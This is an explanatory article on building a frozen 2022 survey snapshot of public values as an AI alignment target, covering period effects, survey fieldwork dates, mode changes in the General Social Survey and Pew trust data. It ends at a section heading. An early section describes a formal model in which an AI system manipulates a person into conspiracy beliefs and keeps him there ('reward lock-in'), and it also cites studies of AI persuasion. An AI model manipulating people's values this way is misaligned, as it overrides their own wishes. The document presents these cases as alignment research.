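# How the events of 2020–2022 would shape a frozen snapshot of public values

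## What a values snapshot is and how its date gets into it

A values snapshot is a record of a public's answers to questions about its values, taken at one date or over a short period and kept fixed as a standard. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to what people want or value. One version takes its date from the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Developers would collect surveys from just before that day, mostly from long-running programmes such as the US General Social Survey and the European Social Survey. They would then judge later AI systems against those answers, however much people's answers had changed since.

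No canonical published text proposes this exact date. The proposal combines two ideas common in the field, that AI systems can change the values they ought to serve and that a standard that moves with those values gives no protection against such a change. But the date also falls in the third year of a pandemic and nine months into a major war in Europe, so a record that excludes the influence of chatbots may still reflect the influence of those events.

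Experiments collected in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) support the worry about AI influence. People who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their own views on policy. GPT-4, when given basic demographic information about the people it addressed, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. Short dialogues with an AI also reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Most people would welcome that last change, which complicates the case for shutting out AI influence altogether. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor forestall legitimate ones. A freeze guards against illegitimate changes but may also block legitimate ones. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024)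 raise this objection in *ProgressGym*, using the example of the abolition of slavery, an advance that a standard from an earlier century would have resisted.

Fixing the target is close to current practice. According to *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), most current alignment work already treats values as stable targets that developers specify in advance. The snapshot adds a date and a public source. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the normative problem of choosing a target, the epistemic problem of finding out what people want, and the dynamic problem of a target that changes. A freeze removes the dynamic problem by stipulating that the target won't change. The epistemic problem then matters more, because nobody will correct a measurement error later.

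Builders have practical reasons to date a snapshot before ChatGPT. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two representative Swiss surveys, of 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 people in July and August 2023. Acceptance of AI fell in four of seven decision-making scenarios, and demand for human oversight rose. The comparison cannot prove that ChatGPT caused these changes, but a builder who had waited until 2023 would have recorded a warier public. Some researchers also fear that chatbots now fill in online surveys, though a study reported in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found that this was not yet happening.

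AI was already influencing people before November 2022. Recommender systems, which select what people see on video sites and social media, had been in use for years. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, count YouTube's recommendations among the systems that shape what people come to want. A snapshot from November 2022 excludes the effects of ChatGPT and its successors but includes whatever effects earlier algorithms had already had.

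### Judging everything by the starting point

The nearest formal counterpart to the proposal comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They begin with the Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI system that acts step by step. At step $t$ the world is in state $s_t$, the system takes action $a_t$, the world moves to state $s_{t+1}$, and a reward function $R$ scores the move. The system looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues then add a cognitive state $\theta$ for the person whom the system serves. It covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the score of one and the same move can depend on it. Someone must now decide which $\theta$ does the scoring. Under the "initial reward" objective it is always $\theta_0$, the person's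 state at the start:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps. Replacing $\theta_0$ with $\theta_t$ gives the "real-time reward" objective, which scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment.

A hypothetical man called Bob illustrates the difference between real-time reward and initial reward. At each step, the AI system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. Bob scores exposure at −100 in his natural state and at +100 as a conspiracy theorist. Under real-time reward, the best policy over any run longer than two steps is to convert him, because the later good scores outweigh the first bad one. Under initial reward, if Bob starts in his natural state, every exposure counts as −100, so the system leaves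 him alone.

If Bob instead starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under the same objective is to expose him to conspiracy theories at every step. If he recovers by chance, the best policy is to draw him back in, against his new wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Measuring his preferences again from time to time may not fix it, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one.

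The two cases differ only in when the measurement is made, and the objective contains no test of whether that was a good moment. The mathematics can't provide one either, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a different story about the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. The builder of a 2022 snapshot has a similar problem, since survey figures from the third year of a pandemic don't show whether the public was in its "natural" state. Bob is an exaggerated example, though. Events may change the public's answers to some questions but not others, so the size of the problem has to be judged from evidence, question by question.

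Even when the starting state is good, a frozen standard can give an AI system a reason to change people. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike being one. Initial reward favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, although by then he would score every step at −10.

The snapshot matches this objective closely but not exactly. The model describes one person, though Carroll and colleagues think it would extend easily to the combined preferences of a group. For a system deployed in 2027, the initial state would strictly be that of 2027. Applying the values of 2022 to it resembles what the paper calls "privileged reward", where a designer declares one set of preferences correct and uses it throughout. That requires an explicit normative choice, which the word "initial" tends to obscure.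 The alternatives also have problems, since each of the paper's eight objectives either leaves room for undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often allows only inaction.

### Values, attitudes and trust

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes research on value alignment for rarely trying to define values. The omission matters for a snapshot because surveys collect several kinds of answer under the name "values", and there is reason to expect events to affect them differently.

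Basic values are broad priorities such as security, tradition, freedom or care for others. Kanwal and Tran place them in the most abstract of four layers of preference, above short-term wants, practical goals and identity, and describe them as relatively persistent. An attitude is an opinion about a particular object, such as abortion law or the European Union. It can change because the object has changed. For example, "abortion law" meant something different to an American in July 2022 than it had in May. Trust in an institution is a judgment about how it will behave, based partly on what it has done recently. A woman who ranks security above almost everything else may trust her government's health agency in 2019 and distrust it in 2022 because she still cares just as much about security.

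A snapshot that combines these answers will therefore mix people's priorities with their judgments of current affairs. Events can also affect basic values. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which scarcity pushes people towards immediate relief and away from longer-term considerations, so a respondent in a crisis may stress safety more than they would a few years later.

### Age, period and cohort

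Survey researchers attribute differences in answers to three kinds of effect. An age effect comes from growing older. A cohort effect is shared by people born in the same years, often because of what they lived through when young. A period effect influences people of all ages at about the same time because of something happening then, and this is how a snapshot comes to reflect its date.

A single survey cannot separate the effects of age, period (the year of the survey) and cohort (the year of birth), because period equals cohort plus age. A 70-year-old born in 1952, for example, must be answering in 2022. Everyone answers in the same period, so a gap between old and young may come from age or from birth year, and there are no answers from a calmer year to compare with.

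Repeating the survey solves only part of this problem. If agreement with a statement rises by one point a year, and old and young answer alike in each year, the whole public may be moving together. Alternatively, people may gain a point with every year of age, while each birth year scores a point higher than the one before it did at the same age. Both explanations predict the same figures, however many times the survey is repeated. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) states that the straight-line parts of age, period and cohort effects cannot be estimated without extra assumptions, whereas the bends and jumps can. A sudden shift in 2020 is therefore easier to recognise as a period effect than a slow climb over twenty years. Even a jump needs careful interpretation, because events seldom affect everyone alike. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing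 and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) objects to the assumption that the three effects are independent and simply add up, and that objection clearly applies to a pandemic that closed schools and killed mainly old people.

### Four marks that a date can leave

A pulse is a period effect that fades, so that answers return to about their earlier level. A step is a period effect that moves answers to a new level, where they stay. A trend is a movement in one direction that began before the snapshot and continues after it. A mode effect is a difference caused by how people took the survey (in person, by phone or on the web), not by what they think. The table gives an invented example of each, using the share of people who agree that their own safety matters more than other people's freedom.

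| Mark | Invented example | 2014 | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | An epidemic raises agreement, which falls back afterwards | 40% | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| Step | An epidemic raises agreement, which stays high | 40% | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| Trend | Agreement climbs at the same pace throughout | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Mode effect | Opinion stands still, but people answer more frankly on the web than they did to an interviewer at the door | 40% | 40% | 55% | 55% |

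Every row has 40% in 2018 and 55% in 2022, so a builder who compares the snapshot only with the survey before it cannot tell the four cases apart. The builder can identify the pulse with a later survey and the trend with an earlier one. The step and the mode effect have the same figures in all four years, so the builder can tell them apart only from the record of how the survey collected its answers.

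The marks also affect the snapshot in different ways. After a pulse, the frozen figure describes an exceptional moment. After a step, it still describes the public of 2026, and whether such a lasting change ought to count is a moral question as well as a statistical one. With a trend, the figure is right for its own date but becomes a little more outdated each year. With a mode effect, the apparent change did not happen, and the frozen figure may be more or less accurate than the one it is compared with. In the table, the franker web answers from 2022 are closer to what people think than the doorstep answers from 2018.

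The model of Tomašev and colleagues puts numbers on the trend. Each simulated person has an AI assistant that holds a model of the person's values and moves it towards their current values by a fraction $\lambda$ at every step. The assistant's model in turn pulls on the person with strength $\alpha$, and the social environment pulls with strength $w$. If the environment drifts at a steady speed $v$, the person ends up behind it by

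$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\, v$$

With the paper's default settings ($\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$, $w = 0.05$), the lag is 40 steps' worth of drift, compared with 20 for a person no AI influences. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.01 raises the lag to 220. A frozen snapshot corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, where the lag keeps growing. In the simulations, populations also take longer to recover from sudden shocks when their assistants pull on them more strongly.

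Two features of the model limit what a builder can take from it. First, it assumes that people do best when their values fit the current environment, so every lag counts as a loss. Someone who thinks that society has taken a wrong turn need not agree. Second, its shocks change the environment permanently. If a shock were temporary, an anchor set beforehand would help, because it would hold until the shock had passed, but one set during the shock would preserve the disturbance after everyone else had moved on.

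### The events before 30 November 2022

The events that could have left such marks came close together:

- **The Covid-19 pandemic.** The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. The emergency was still in force when ChatGPT appeared.
- **Hostility between US parties.** This has no single starting date, but the presidential election of 3 November 2020, the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and the change of president two weeks later all fall in the period. Midterm elections followed on 8 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT.
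- **The war in Ukraine.** Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022.
- **The Dobbs ruling.** On 24 June 2022 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution confers no right to abortion, which left the matter largely to the states.

The "2022" figure in a snapshot could come from a survey conducted in January, before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Dobbs decision, or from one conducted in October, after both. The record should therefore include the month of the interviews as well as the year.

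## Checking whether the survey changed or the public did

Anyone building a snapshot should first find out when and how people answered each survey that goes into it. In the main international source, most of the answers labelled "2017–2022" date from before the pandemic. In the main American source, the pandemic forced a switch from home visits to the web, and some apparent changes in opinion may come from that switch.

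### The sources and their dates

The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981 and repeats a long questionnaire on religion, politics, family and trust about every five years. It grew out of a similar programme, the European Values Study (EVS). Interviewers for both usually visit people at home. For its seventh wave, the WVS aimed in most countries for a sample as informative as one of 1,200 randomly chosen adults. The two programmes now share a core of identical questions, and the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German archive for social-science data, combines their data on 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories. The General Social Survey (GSS) covers only the United States. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run it since 1972.

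The joint file is the obvious base for a worldwide snapshot, but its fieldwork dates vary widely by country. The table gives the dates for eight countries.

| Country | WVS wave 7 interviews | Method | Position among the events |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28 April – 31 May 2017 | Web and phone | Before the pandemic, the Capitol attack and Dobbs |
| Japan | 5 – 26 September 2019 | Mail | Four months before the WHO declared an emergency |
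| Iran | 24 March – 17 April 2020 | In person | First weeks of the declared pandemic |
| Ukraine | 25 July – 14 August 2020 | In person | During the pandemic, before the full-scale invasion |
| Slovakia | 19 January – 22 February 2022 | In person | Ended two days before the invasion |
| Czechia | 11 February – 13 May 2022 | In person | Began before the invasion and ended after it |
| Great Britain | 2 March – 7 September 2022 | In person, web, post and video | After the invasion |
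| India | 5 June – 2 July 2023 | In person | Six months after ChatGPT's release |

GESIS's full list shows that 46 of the 66 WVS countries and territories and 34 of the 36 EVS countries had finished interviewing before 11 March 2020, when the WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic. Only eight WVS countries held any interviews in 2022, and no interviews took place between 7 September and the release of ChatGPT. A "2022" snapshot from this file would therefore describe most of the world as it was before the pandemic. This limits some of the effects described above, but the different interview dates make countries hard to compare. A gap between Japanese and British answers about national security could reflect a lasting difference between the two publics, or just changes over the two and a half years between the surveys.

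The American answers were already five and a half years old when ChatGPT appeared, so they predate the pandemic and Dobbs. The Indian answers, by contrast, are too recent for a snapshot that excludes everything after 30 November 2022. The European Values Study records that the WVS added India in its final update of April 2024, though the file kept its "2017–2022" label. Perhaps few Indian respondents had used a chatbot by June 2023, but a builder who applies that cutoff has to leave India out or use an older wave.

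Ten countries took part in both programmes, so the file also has some useful repeat surveys. Interviewers put the shared questions to Czechs and Slovaks in late 2017 and again in early 2022, in person both times. The Slovak pair is especially useful because the second survey ended just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A change between the two could come from the pandemic or anything else in those four years, but not from the full-scale war. Great Britain also has surveys from 2018 and 2022, but the first was entirely in person, while the second added web and postal questionnaires.

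### How benchmarks store the answers

Researchers who test AI models against surveys usually store a country's answer as a response distribution, the share of people who chose each option. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models know that attitudes have changed, describes the usual method, which is to remove "don't know" and other invalid answers, weight the respondents so that groups underrepresented in the sample count for more, and then calculate the shares. If two people with weight 1 agree and one person with weight 2 disagrees, the distribution is 50% agree and 50% disagree.

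Even the routine step of removing "don't know" answers can introduce errors when the interview method changes. In a study that ran several methods side by side, Pew Research Center (2025) found that people on the phone sometimes volunteered "I don't know", which the web and paper questionnaires did not offer. On the web, people who would have given that answer by phone have to pick a side or skip the question.

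To compare two distributions, benchmarks often use the normalized Wasserstein distance. It applies to questions whose options have an order, such as "very good" to "very bad". Number the options from 1 to $K$, and let $F_p(j)$ be the share of people in distribution $p$ who chose option $j$ or any option before it. The distance between $p$ and $q$ is then

$$W(p,q) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left|F_p(j) - F_q(j)\right|$$

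It is the average distance that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, as a fraction of the scale's length. It equals 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when everyone has moved from one end of the scale to the other.

Saha and colleagues give the example of a WVS question in Bangladesh about whether army rule is a good way to govern the country.

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap |
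|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 75.6 points. Dividing by three, one less than the number of options, gives 25.2 points, or a distance of about 0.25. That is a very large change, yet "very bad" was the most common answer in both years. A snapshot that kept only the most common answer would show no change. Conversely, between 1987 and 1992 the most common American answer about conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs went from "not very strong" to "strong", even though the distance was only 0.024. Among the benchmark's questions whose distributions had shifted, 68.2% kept the same most common answer. A builder should therefore freeze the whole distribution.

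The distance measures the size of a change, not its cause. All four rows of the invented table in the previous section have the same distance between 2018 and 2022, 0.15. The distance can't be negative, so chance differences between two samples would produce a small one even if the public had not changed.

*ChronoCulture* applies this measure to 408 questions from the WVS and the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a group of national surveys that ask shared questions on a different topic each year. It pairs the oldest and newest answers to the same question in the same country, which gives 10,360 pairs across 72 countries. Saha and colleagues count 2,607 pairs as stable, with a distance of 0.03 or less. In 2,218 pairs, about a fifth, the answers moved by at least a tenth of the scale. A frozen snapshot would therefore become much less accurate on some questions than on others.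 Because each pair has only two dates, often decades apart, the counts don't show how much of the movement came after 2020.

### Why a language model cannot supply a missing year

A builder who finds that the American answers date from 2017 might ask a language model to estimate the 2022 ones. Earlier research gives some support for this. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared models' estimates of response distributions with the WVS. Its alignment score is 1 minus the normalized distance, averaged over questions. GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 0.86 over the countries of wave 7. On 75 questions that appear in waves 5, 6 and 7, the models matched the latest wave most closely, which suggests that they reflect recent opinion.

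Saha and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3, a harder test. They asked each model for the distribution of answers in a named country and year, then asked again with only the year changed. They tested each model only on the three-quarters of questions where it had shown some knowledge of the country, so ignorance can't explain much of the result. In 80–87% of the pairs where the public had changed, depending on the model, both predictions were closer to the real answers from one year than to those from the other. In only 9–15% was each prediction closer to the answers from its own year. GPT-5.4 came within 0.10 of the real answers for both years in 80% of the stable pairs, but in only 20% of the pairs with the largest shifts.

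Naming the year helped in 20–44% of cases and did harm about as often. When the request named no year, the newest survey was the closest match in slightly under half of cases. This conflicts less with Liu and colleagues' result than it may seem to, because they compared average scores over three recent waves, while Saha and colleagues looked for the best match question by question, in records that go back as far as 1985. Models carry a rough picture of recent opinion, but it can't be reliably dated. A builder needs real interviews from the right months, and can't use a model to estimate what the public would have said in a calmer year.

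### How the pandemic changed the General Social Survey

For the United States, the GSS has interviews from the right months, but its method changed. Until 2018, NORC collected nearly all its answers in people's homes and a few by phone. According to NORC's *2016-2020 GSS Panel Methodological Primer*, the pandemic led it to split the 2020 round into two studies. In one, NORC went back to people who had taken part in 2016 or 2018. In the other, known to data users as the 2021 GSS, it wrote to a new sample of addresses and asked people to answer on the web. In 2022 and 2024, NORC combined home visits, web questionnaires and some phone interviews.

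Other American series have similar breaks. The American National Election Studies (2021) conducted its 2020 interviews only by web, video and phone. Schapiro, Bautista and Wells point out in *Assessing the impact of two data collection methodologies on ISSP opinion questions* that the GSS also carries the American part of the ISSP. A benchmark that uses recent ISSP data for the United States is therefore affected by the GSS's change of method.

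In *What's New in 2024*, NORC asks everyone who publishes results from 2021, 2022 or 2024 to include a warning that departures from earlier trends may reflect real change, the new methods, or both, and that users should take "extra care" to tell them apart. A snapshot dated November 2022 would rest on the 2021 and 2022 rounds.

Besides mode effects, the new method can alter the figures through nonresponse, because it reaches different people.

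NORC looked for signs of mode effects in 163 of the most widely used questions. NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* compares web and in-person answers after allowing for age, sex, race, education and other characteristics. It lists 23 questions as likely to be sensitive to the method and 21 more as needing further study. Some causes are easy to see. On the ideal number of children, web respondents could see the option "As many as you want", while an interviewer recorded it only if someone volunteered it. Other differences have no such simple explanation:

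- Web respondents expressed less confidence in education, Congress and medicine.
- They reported much less religious activity and belief.
- They more often counted as political independents who lean to neither party.
- On several questions about public spending, they preferred "too much" or "too little" to the middle option.

The list for further study includes abortion for any reason, prayer, and the role of women at work. The less sensitive questions include most of the other abortion questions, as well as those on belief in God, gun laws and the death penalty. NORC warns that the differences are not pure mode effects, because web and in-person respondents may also differ in ways its adjustment does not cover.

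### The apparent collapse of intense religion

Religion shows how much nonresponse can matter. Before the pandemic, sociologists disagreed about whether the most religious part of the American public was shrinking. Landon Schnabel and Sean Bock argued in 2017 that only moderate religion was in decline. Voas and Chaves replied that intense religion was shrinking too, but so slowly that Schnabel and Bock had missed it. In the 2021 figures, the shares of Americans who took the Bible literally, prayed often or had a strong religious affiliation all dropped sharply. Michael Hout, a sociologist who has long tracked these measures, said that they "fell off a cliff". Neither side of the earlier debate had described anything like this drop.

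Schnabel, Bock and Hout suspected that the survey had changed rather than the public. Baptist Standard's *Did faith fall off a cliff during COVID?* (2022) describes how they tested this. A fresh sample can't show who is missing, because nobody knows what the people who ignored the invitation would have said. The re-interviews avoided this problem because NORC still had everyone's earlier answers, including those of people who did not come back. The three sociologists compared the people who retook the survey with those who did not. In the full 2016 sample, 36% had said they took the Bible literally, compared with 25% among those who completed the follow-up.

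A loss of respondents could thus produce an apparent fall of 11 points even if nobody changed their mind. It is reasonable to infer that the fresh 2021 sample was distorted in the same way, but the re-interviews can't confirm it. Any survey loses people between rounds, and they don't show how many religious people would have dropped out if interviewers had come to the door. But the fresh sample's low response rate left a lot of room for this distortion. Religion Watch's *Current Research* puts the rate at 17%, whereas the 2022 round, with home visits restored, reached about 50%.

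Weighting does not fix this. According to NORC's *GSS Post-Stratification Weights Memo*, the weights match the sample to the census on education, sex, marital status, age, region, race, Hispanic origin and birth in the United States, but not on religion. If devout graduates in their forties refuse more often than others in that group, the weights make up the shortfall from those who replied, who are less devout on average.

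The question about religious affiliation also changed. NORC reports that its 2021 redesign seems to have inflated the number of Christians it could not assign to a denomination, and that the effect differed between web and in-person interviews. This inflation alone could lower any count of evangelicals based on denomination.

Ryan Burge, a political scientist who studies Americans without a religion, takes a more favourable view of the 2021 survey. He argues that people overstate their faith to an interviewer because religion still looks respectable, and that they answer more honestly on a screen. He also notes that the 2021 figure for people with no religion, about 30%, agreed with other surveys, while earlier rounds of the GSS had found a lower share.

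An experiment from before the pandemic gives him limited support. Pew Research Center (2015) randomly assigned members of its regular web panel to answer by phone (1,494 people) or on the web (1,509), which removes the problem of who was willing to take part. Most questions on religion gave similar results, though web respondents were somewhat more likely to say they seldom or never attended services. People may give more pious answers to an interviewer in their home than to one on the phone. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that frankness alone explains a sudden drop on so many measures.

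Burge and the three sociologists are partly answering different questions, since he is concerned with the level of religion in 2021 and they are concerned with the change since 2016. If earlier figures came from interviews at home, web answers could be more accurate about churchgoing and still give a false picture of the change. The level matters most for a snapshot because that is the number the builder freezes, and the missing believers remain a problem for that number however honestly the others answered. The difficulty extends beyond the GSS. Conrad and Hackett (2026), in *How Measurement Changes Can Exaggerate the Growth of Religious "Nones"*, accept that the population without a religion has grown in many countries, but find that changes in measurement have sometimes exaggerated the growth.

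People who did not return for re-interviews were also more distrustful of institutions and less connected to civic life and the internet, so their absence would make the public look more trusting than it was. But web respondents expressed less confidence in several institutions than people interviewed in person. Because these two errors have opposite effects, a figure that looks steady from 2018 to 2021 could contain both.

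### Checks that a builder can run

The simplest check is to compare only the in-person answers from 2022 with those from 2018, but NORC advises against this. Its standard weights are meant for the whole sample, and the people interviewed at home in 2022 were recruited in different ways. Some were offered a visit first, while others were visited only after they had ignored an invitation to the web questionnaire. The check works much better where the method never changed, as in the Czech and Slovak surveys.

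Mode-specific weights remove part of the difficulty. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* constructs them for 2022 and 2024. One set is for people interviewed in person or by phone, the other is for web respondents, and each adjusts its group to match the same population totals for characteristics such as age and education. The builder can then calculate a national figure from each group for the same year. The in-person and phone figure was closer to the 2016–2018 average on 70% of 143 attitude questions, and the web figure was closer on 30%. Because the weighted groups match on these characteristics, demographics can't account for all of the difference between them.

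The 70% doesn't measure how often the in-person figure is right, because if opinion really moved after 2018, the figure closer to the old one may be the worse of the two. How closely the in-person and web figures agree is more informative. Suppose that 40% supported some policy in 2018. If the 2022 figures are 50% in person and 52% on the web, the survey method is unlikely to explain the rise. If they are 41% and 52%, the method may explain nearly all of it, and the builder should record both numbers, not their average. Figures that agree could still both be wrong, because people who refuse every kind of survey are missing from both groups.

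The best evidence on the 2022 round comes from an experiment within it, which Wells, Christian and colleagues (2024) describe in *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs in the General Social Survey*. For this test, NORC randomly assigned households to one of two sequences. In one, interviewers visited first, and people who had not responded could then answer on the web. In the other, the web invitation came first, and interviewers followed up about 20% of those who had not responded. Wells and colleagues compared the sequences on 614 possible answers to 177 questions.

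After the first stage, 30% of the answers differed significantly between the two groups. People who had answered on the web were more often white, married and college-educated. After the follow-up, fewer than 4% of the answers differed significantly, about as many as chance would produce, and 83% of the differences were within three percentage points. Both sequences reached a response rate of about 50%.

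The 2022 figures as a whole hardly depend on which method came first, so a builder can treat the full sample as a fairly robust measurement of that year. The experiment also shows why a single-method survey, such as that of 2021, deserves less confidence. But it does not show how much had changed since 2018, the last round before the pandemic, because both sequences ended as a mixture of web and home interviews and neither reproduced the old design. The data file records each person's sequence for 2022 and 2024 in a variable named *modesequence*, so the builder can repeat the comparison for any question in the snapshot.

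These checks will give different results for similar questions. According to NORC's review, answers about confidence in medicine are likely to depend on the interview method, while answers about confidence in the scientific community are less likely to.

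## Trust in scientists and government after the pandemic

Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans' confidence in scientists are a good place to start looking for the pandemic's effects, because they cover the years before, during and after it with hardly any change of method. Pew asks members of its panel how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests: a great deal, a fair amount, not too much or none at all. The panel answered entirely online from October 2016 to June 2024, and in October 2025 only 166 of 5,111 people answered by phone. The series therefore avoids the break that the pandemic caused in the GSS.

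Pew's panel also has a weakness, its low response rate. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3%, which accounts for refusals and dropouts at every stage. But Pew weights the panel to match the population on religion and party as well as age, education and race, which gives some protection against the loss of devout respondents that seems to have distorted the GSS in 2021.

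The table shows the share of US adults who have a great deal of confidence in scientists, and the share who have at least a fair amount. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| Survey | All: great deal | All: at least fair | Republicans: great deal | Republicans: at least fair | Democrats: great deal | Democrats: at least fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 35% | 86% | 27% | 82% | 43% | 91% |
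| April 2020 | 39% | 87% | 27% | 85% | 52% | 91% |
| November 2020 | 39% | 84% | 22% | 77% | 55% | 91% |
| December 2021 | 29% | 77% | 13% | 63% | 43% | 90% |
| September 2022 | 28% | 77% | 15% | 63% | 41% | 89% |
| October 2023 | 23% | 73% | 11% | 61% | 37% | 86% |
| October 2024 | 26% | 76% | 12% | 66% | 40% | 88% |
| October 2025 | 28% | 77% | 13% | 65% | 44% | 90% |

Most of the fall in confidence in scientists came between November 2020 and December 2021. The national figure had settled by September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, then dipped in 2023 and returned to its 2022 level in 2025. A snapshot taken a year later, in 2023, would have shown confidence four points lower. The change from 2024 to 2025 means little because Pew asked only half the sample about scientists, with a margin of error of 2.4 points.

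Whether 2022 was a low point depends on the starting year. The share with at least a fair amount of confidence was already rising before the pandemic, from 76% in 2016 to 79% in early 2018 and 82% at the end of 2018. The 2022 figure is nine points below the 2019 figure but level with 2016. The normalized Wasserstein distance introduced in the previous section, which takes all four answers into account, shows the same pattern. It is about 0.08 between April 2020 and September 2022, 0.03 between 2016 and 2022, and 0.01 between 2022 and 2025. Some of the early rise may come from the panel itself, since Pew recruited members by phone until 2018 and by post afterwards.

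### A pulse in one party and a step in the other

The share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell by 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021, and it has stayed within three points of that lower level since. Republicans and people who lean Republican made up 46% of the adults in Pew's 2025 survey. If their share was similar in 2021, their 22-point drop would lower the national figure by about ten points, which would account for the entire national decline.

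The share of Democrats with a "great deal" of confidence rose from 43% before the pandemic to 55% in November 2020 and was back at 43% a year later. This large pulse is not apparent in the last column of the table because it took place almost entirely among people who already had a fair amount of confidence. Among Republicans, the "great deal" share halved and did not recover, which is a step. The national "great deal" figure for 2020 combined the beginning of both changes, which partly cancelled out.

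White Americans used to express more confidence in scientists than Black Americans did, but by 2022 this gap had largely closed. Kennedy and Kikuchi trace the change to White Republicans, whose confidence fell from 85% in April 2020 to 64% in 2025, while Black Americans' confidence is now about what it was five years ago. A snapshot that stored answers by race but not by party would show similar confidence in the two groups but would miss the decline among White Republicans.

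### How the cut-off changes the verdict

Since 1973, the GSS has asked a slightly different question, about confidence in the people running the scientific community, with three possible answers: a great deal, only some, or hardly any. Pearson's *The surprising truth about trust in science* (2026) reports that the share with at least some confidence stayed above 80% throughout the half-century to 2024, but the share with a great deal fell sharply in 2022. Undark's *The Uncertain Resiliency of Public Trust in Science* (2025) puts the share with a great deal at 39% for 2022. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* (Lupia, Allison and colleagues, 2024) found that, despite the drop, the share with at least some confidence was above 85% in every survey from 2000 to 2022.

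These results are compatible. If ten people in a hundred move from "a great deal" to "only some", the first measure falls by ten points and the second does not change. Writers can therefore use the same interviews to report a collapse, with the upper cut-off, or fifty years of stability, with the lower one.

Pew did record a rise in low confidence, probably because its scale has an extra option. A person with mild doubts can answer "not too much" to Pew, which counts as low confidence. In the GSS the nearest answer is likely to be "only some", which counts towards the total with at least some confidence. Between April 2020 and December 2021, the share of Republicans who chose one of Pew's two lowest answers rose from 14% to 36%, but many of them might still not have chosen "hardly any" in the GSS. The 85% from the GSS and the 77% from Pew therefore measure different things, and a builder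 should not average them or use one to check the level of the other.

Pew and the General Social Survey (GSS) both found a loss of strong confidence. Their agreement supports the direction of change because Pew's panel stayed online while the GSS changed its methods.

Survey results also depend on the subject of the question. In 2019, 73% of Americans told Pew that science had had a mostly positive effect on society. That fell to 65% in November 2021 and 57% in 2023, then recovered to 61% in 2025. But when Pew asked whether government investment in research is worthwhile for society over time, 82% said yes in 2019 (in a phone survey), 81% in September 2022, 78% in 2023 and 84% in 2025. Even among Republicans, 76% said yes in 2025. Americans' support for scientific research thus changed much less than their opinion of scientists. The steadier answer is probably more useful for an AI system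 meant to serve the public's priorities.

### The fall in other institutions

In a review for the US National Academies, Lupia and colleagues conclude that confidence in science fell about as much as, or less than, confidence in many other institutions. Pew's figures mostly support this. Between April 2020 and autumn 2023, the share of respondents choosing one of the top two confidence ratings fell by 17 percentage points for public school principals, 14 for scientists, 13 for business leaders, 11 for elected officials, nine each for the military, the police and religious leaders, and six for journalists.

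"Less pronounced" may understate the decline, since only principals lost more points than scientists did. But scientists started from a much higher level, and a group that only 36% of people trust has fewer points to lose. Elected officials and business leaders lost a larger share of the trust they had. Much of the decline in trust in scientists seems to come from declining trust in institutions in general. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, one of the paper's authors, told Pearson that an institutional crisis was being reflected in science.

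If a snapshot contains eight questions, each about confidence in a different institution, a builder who counts the answers separately will record one general loss of confidence as eight findings.

People's answers about trust also have some connection with what they do. Lupia and colleagues describe a panel in five US states that researchers interviewed seven times between April 2020 and March 2021. People who trusted the health authorities more were more likely to say they would get vaccinated. The lower trust figures therefore probably reflect more than grumbling, though a link between trust and willingness to get vaccinated does not show which caused the other.

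### Whether voters changed their minds or their party

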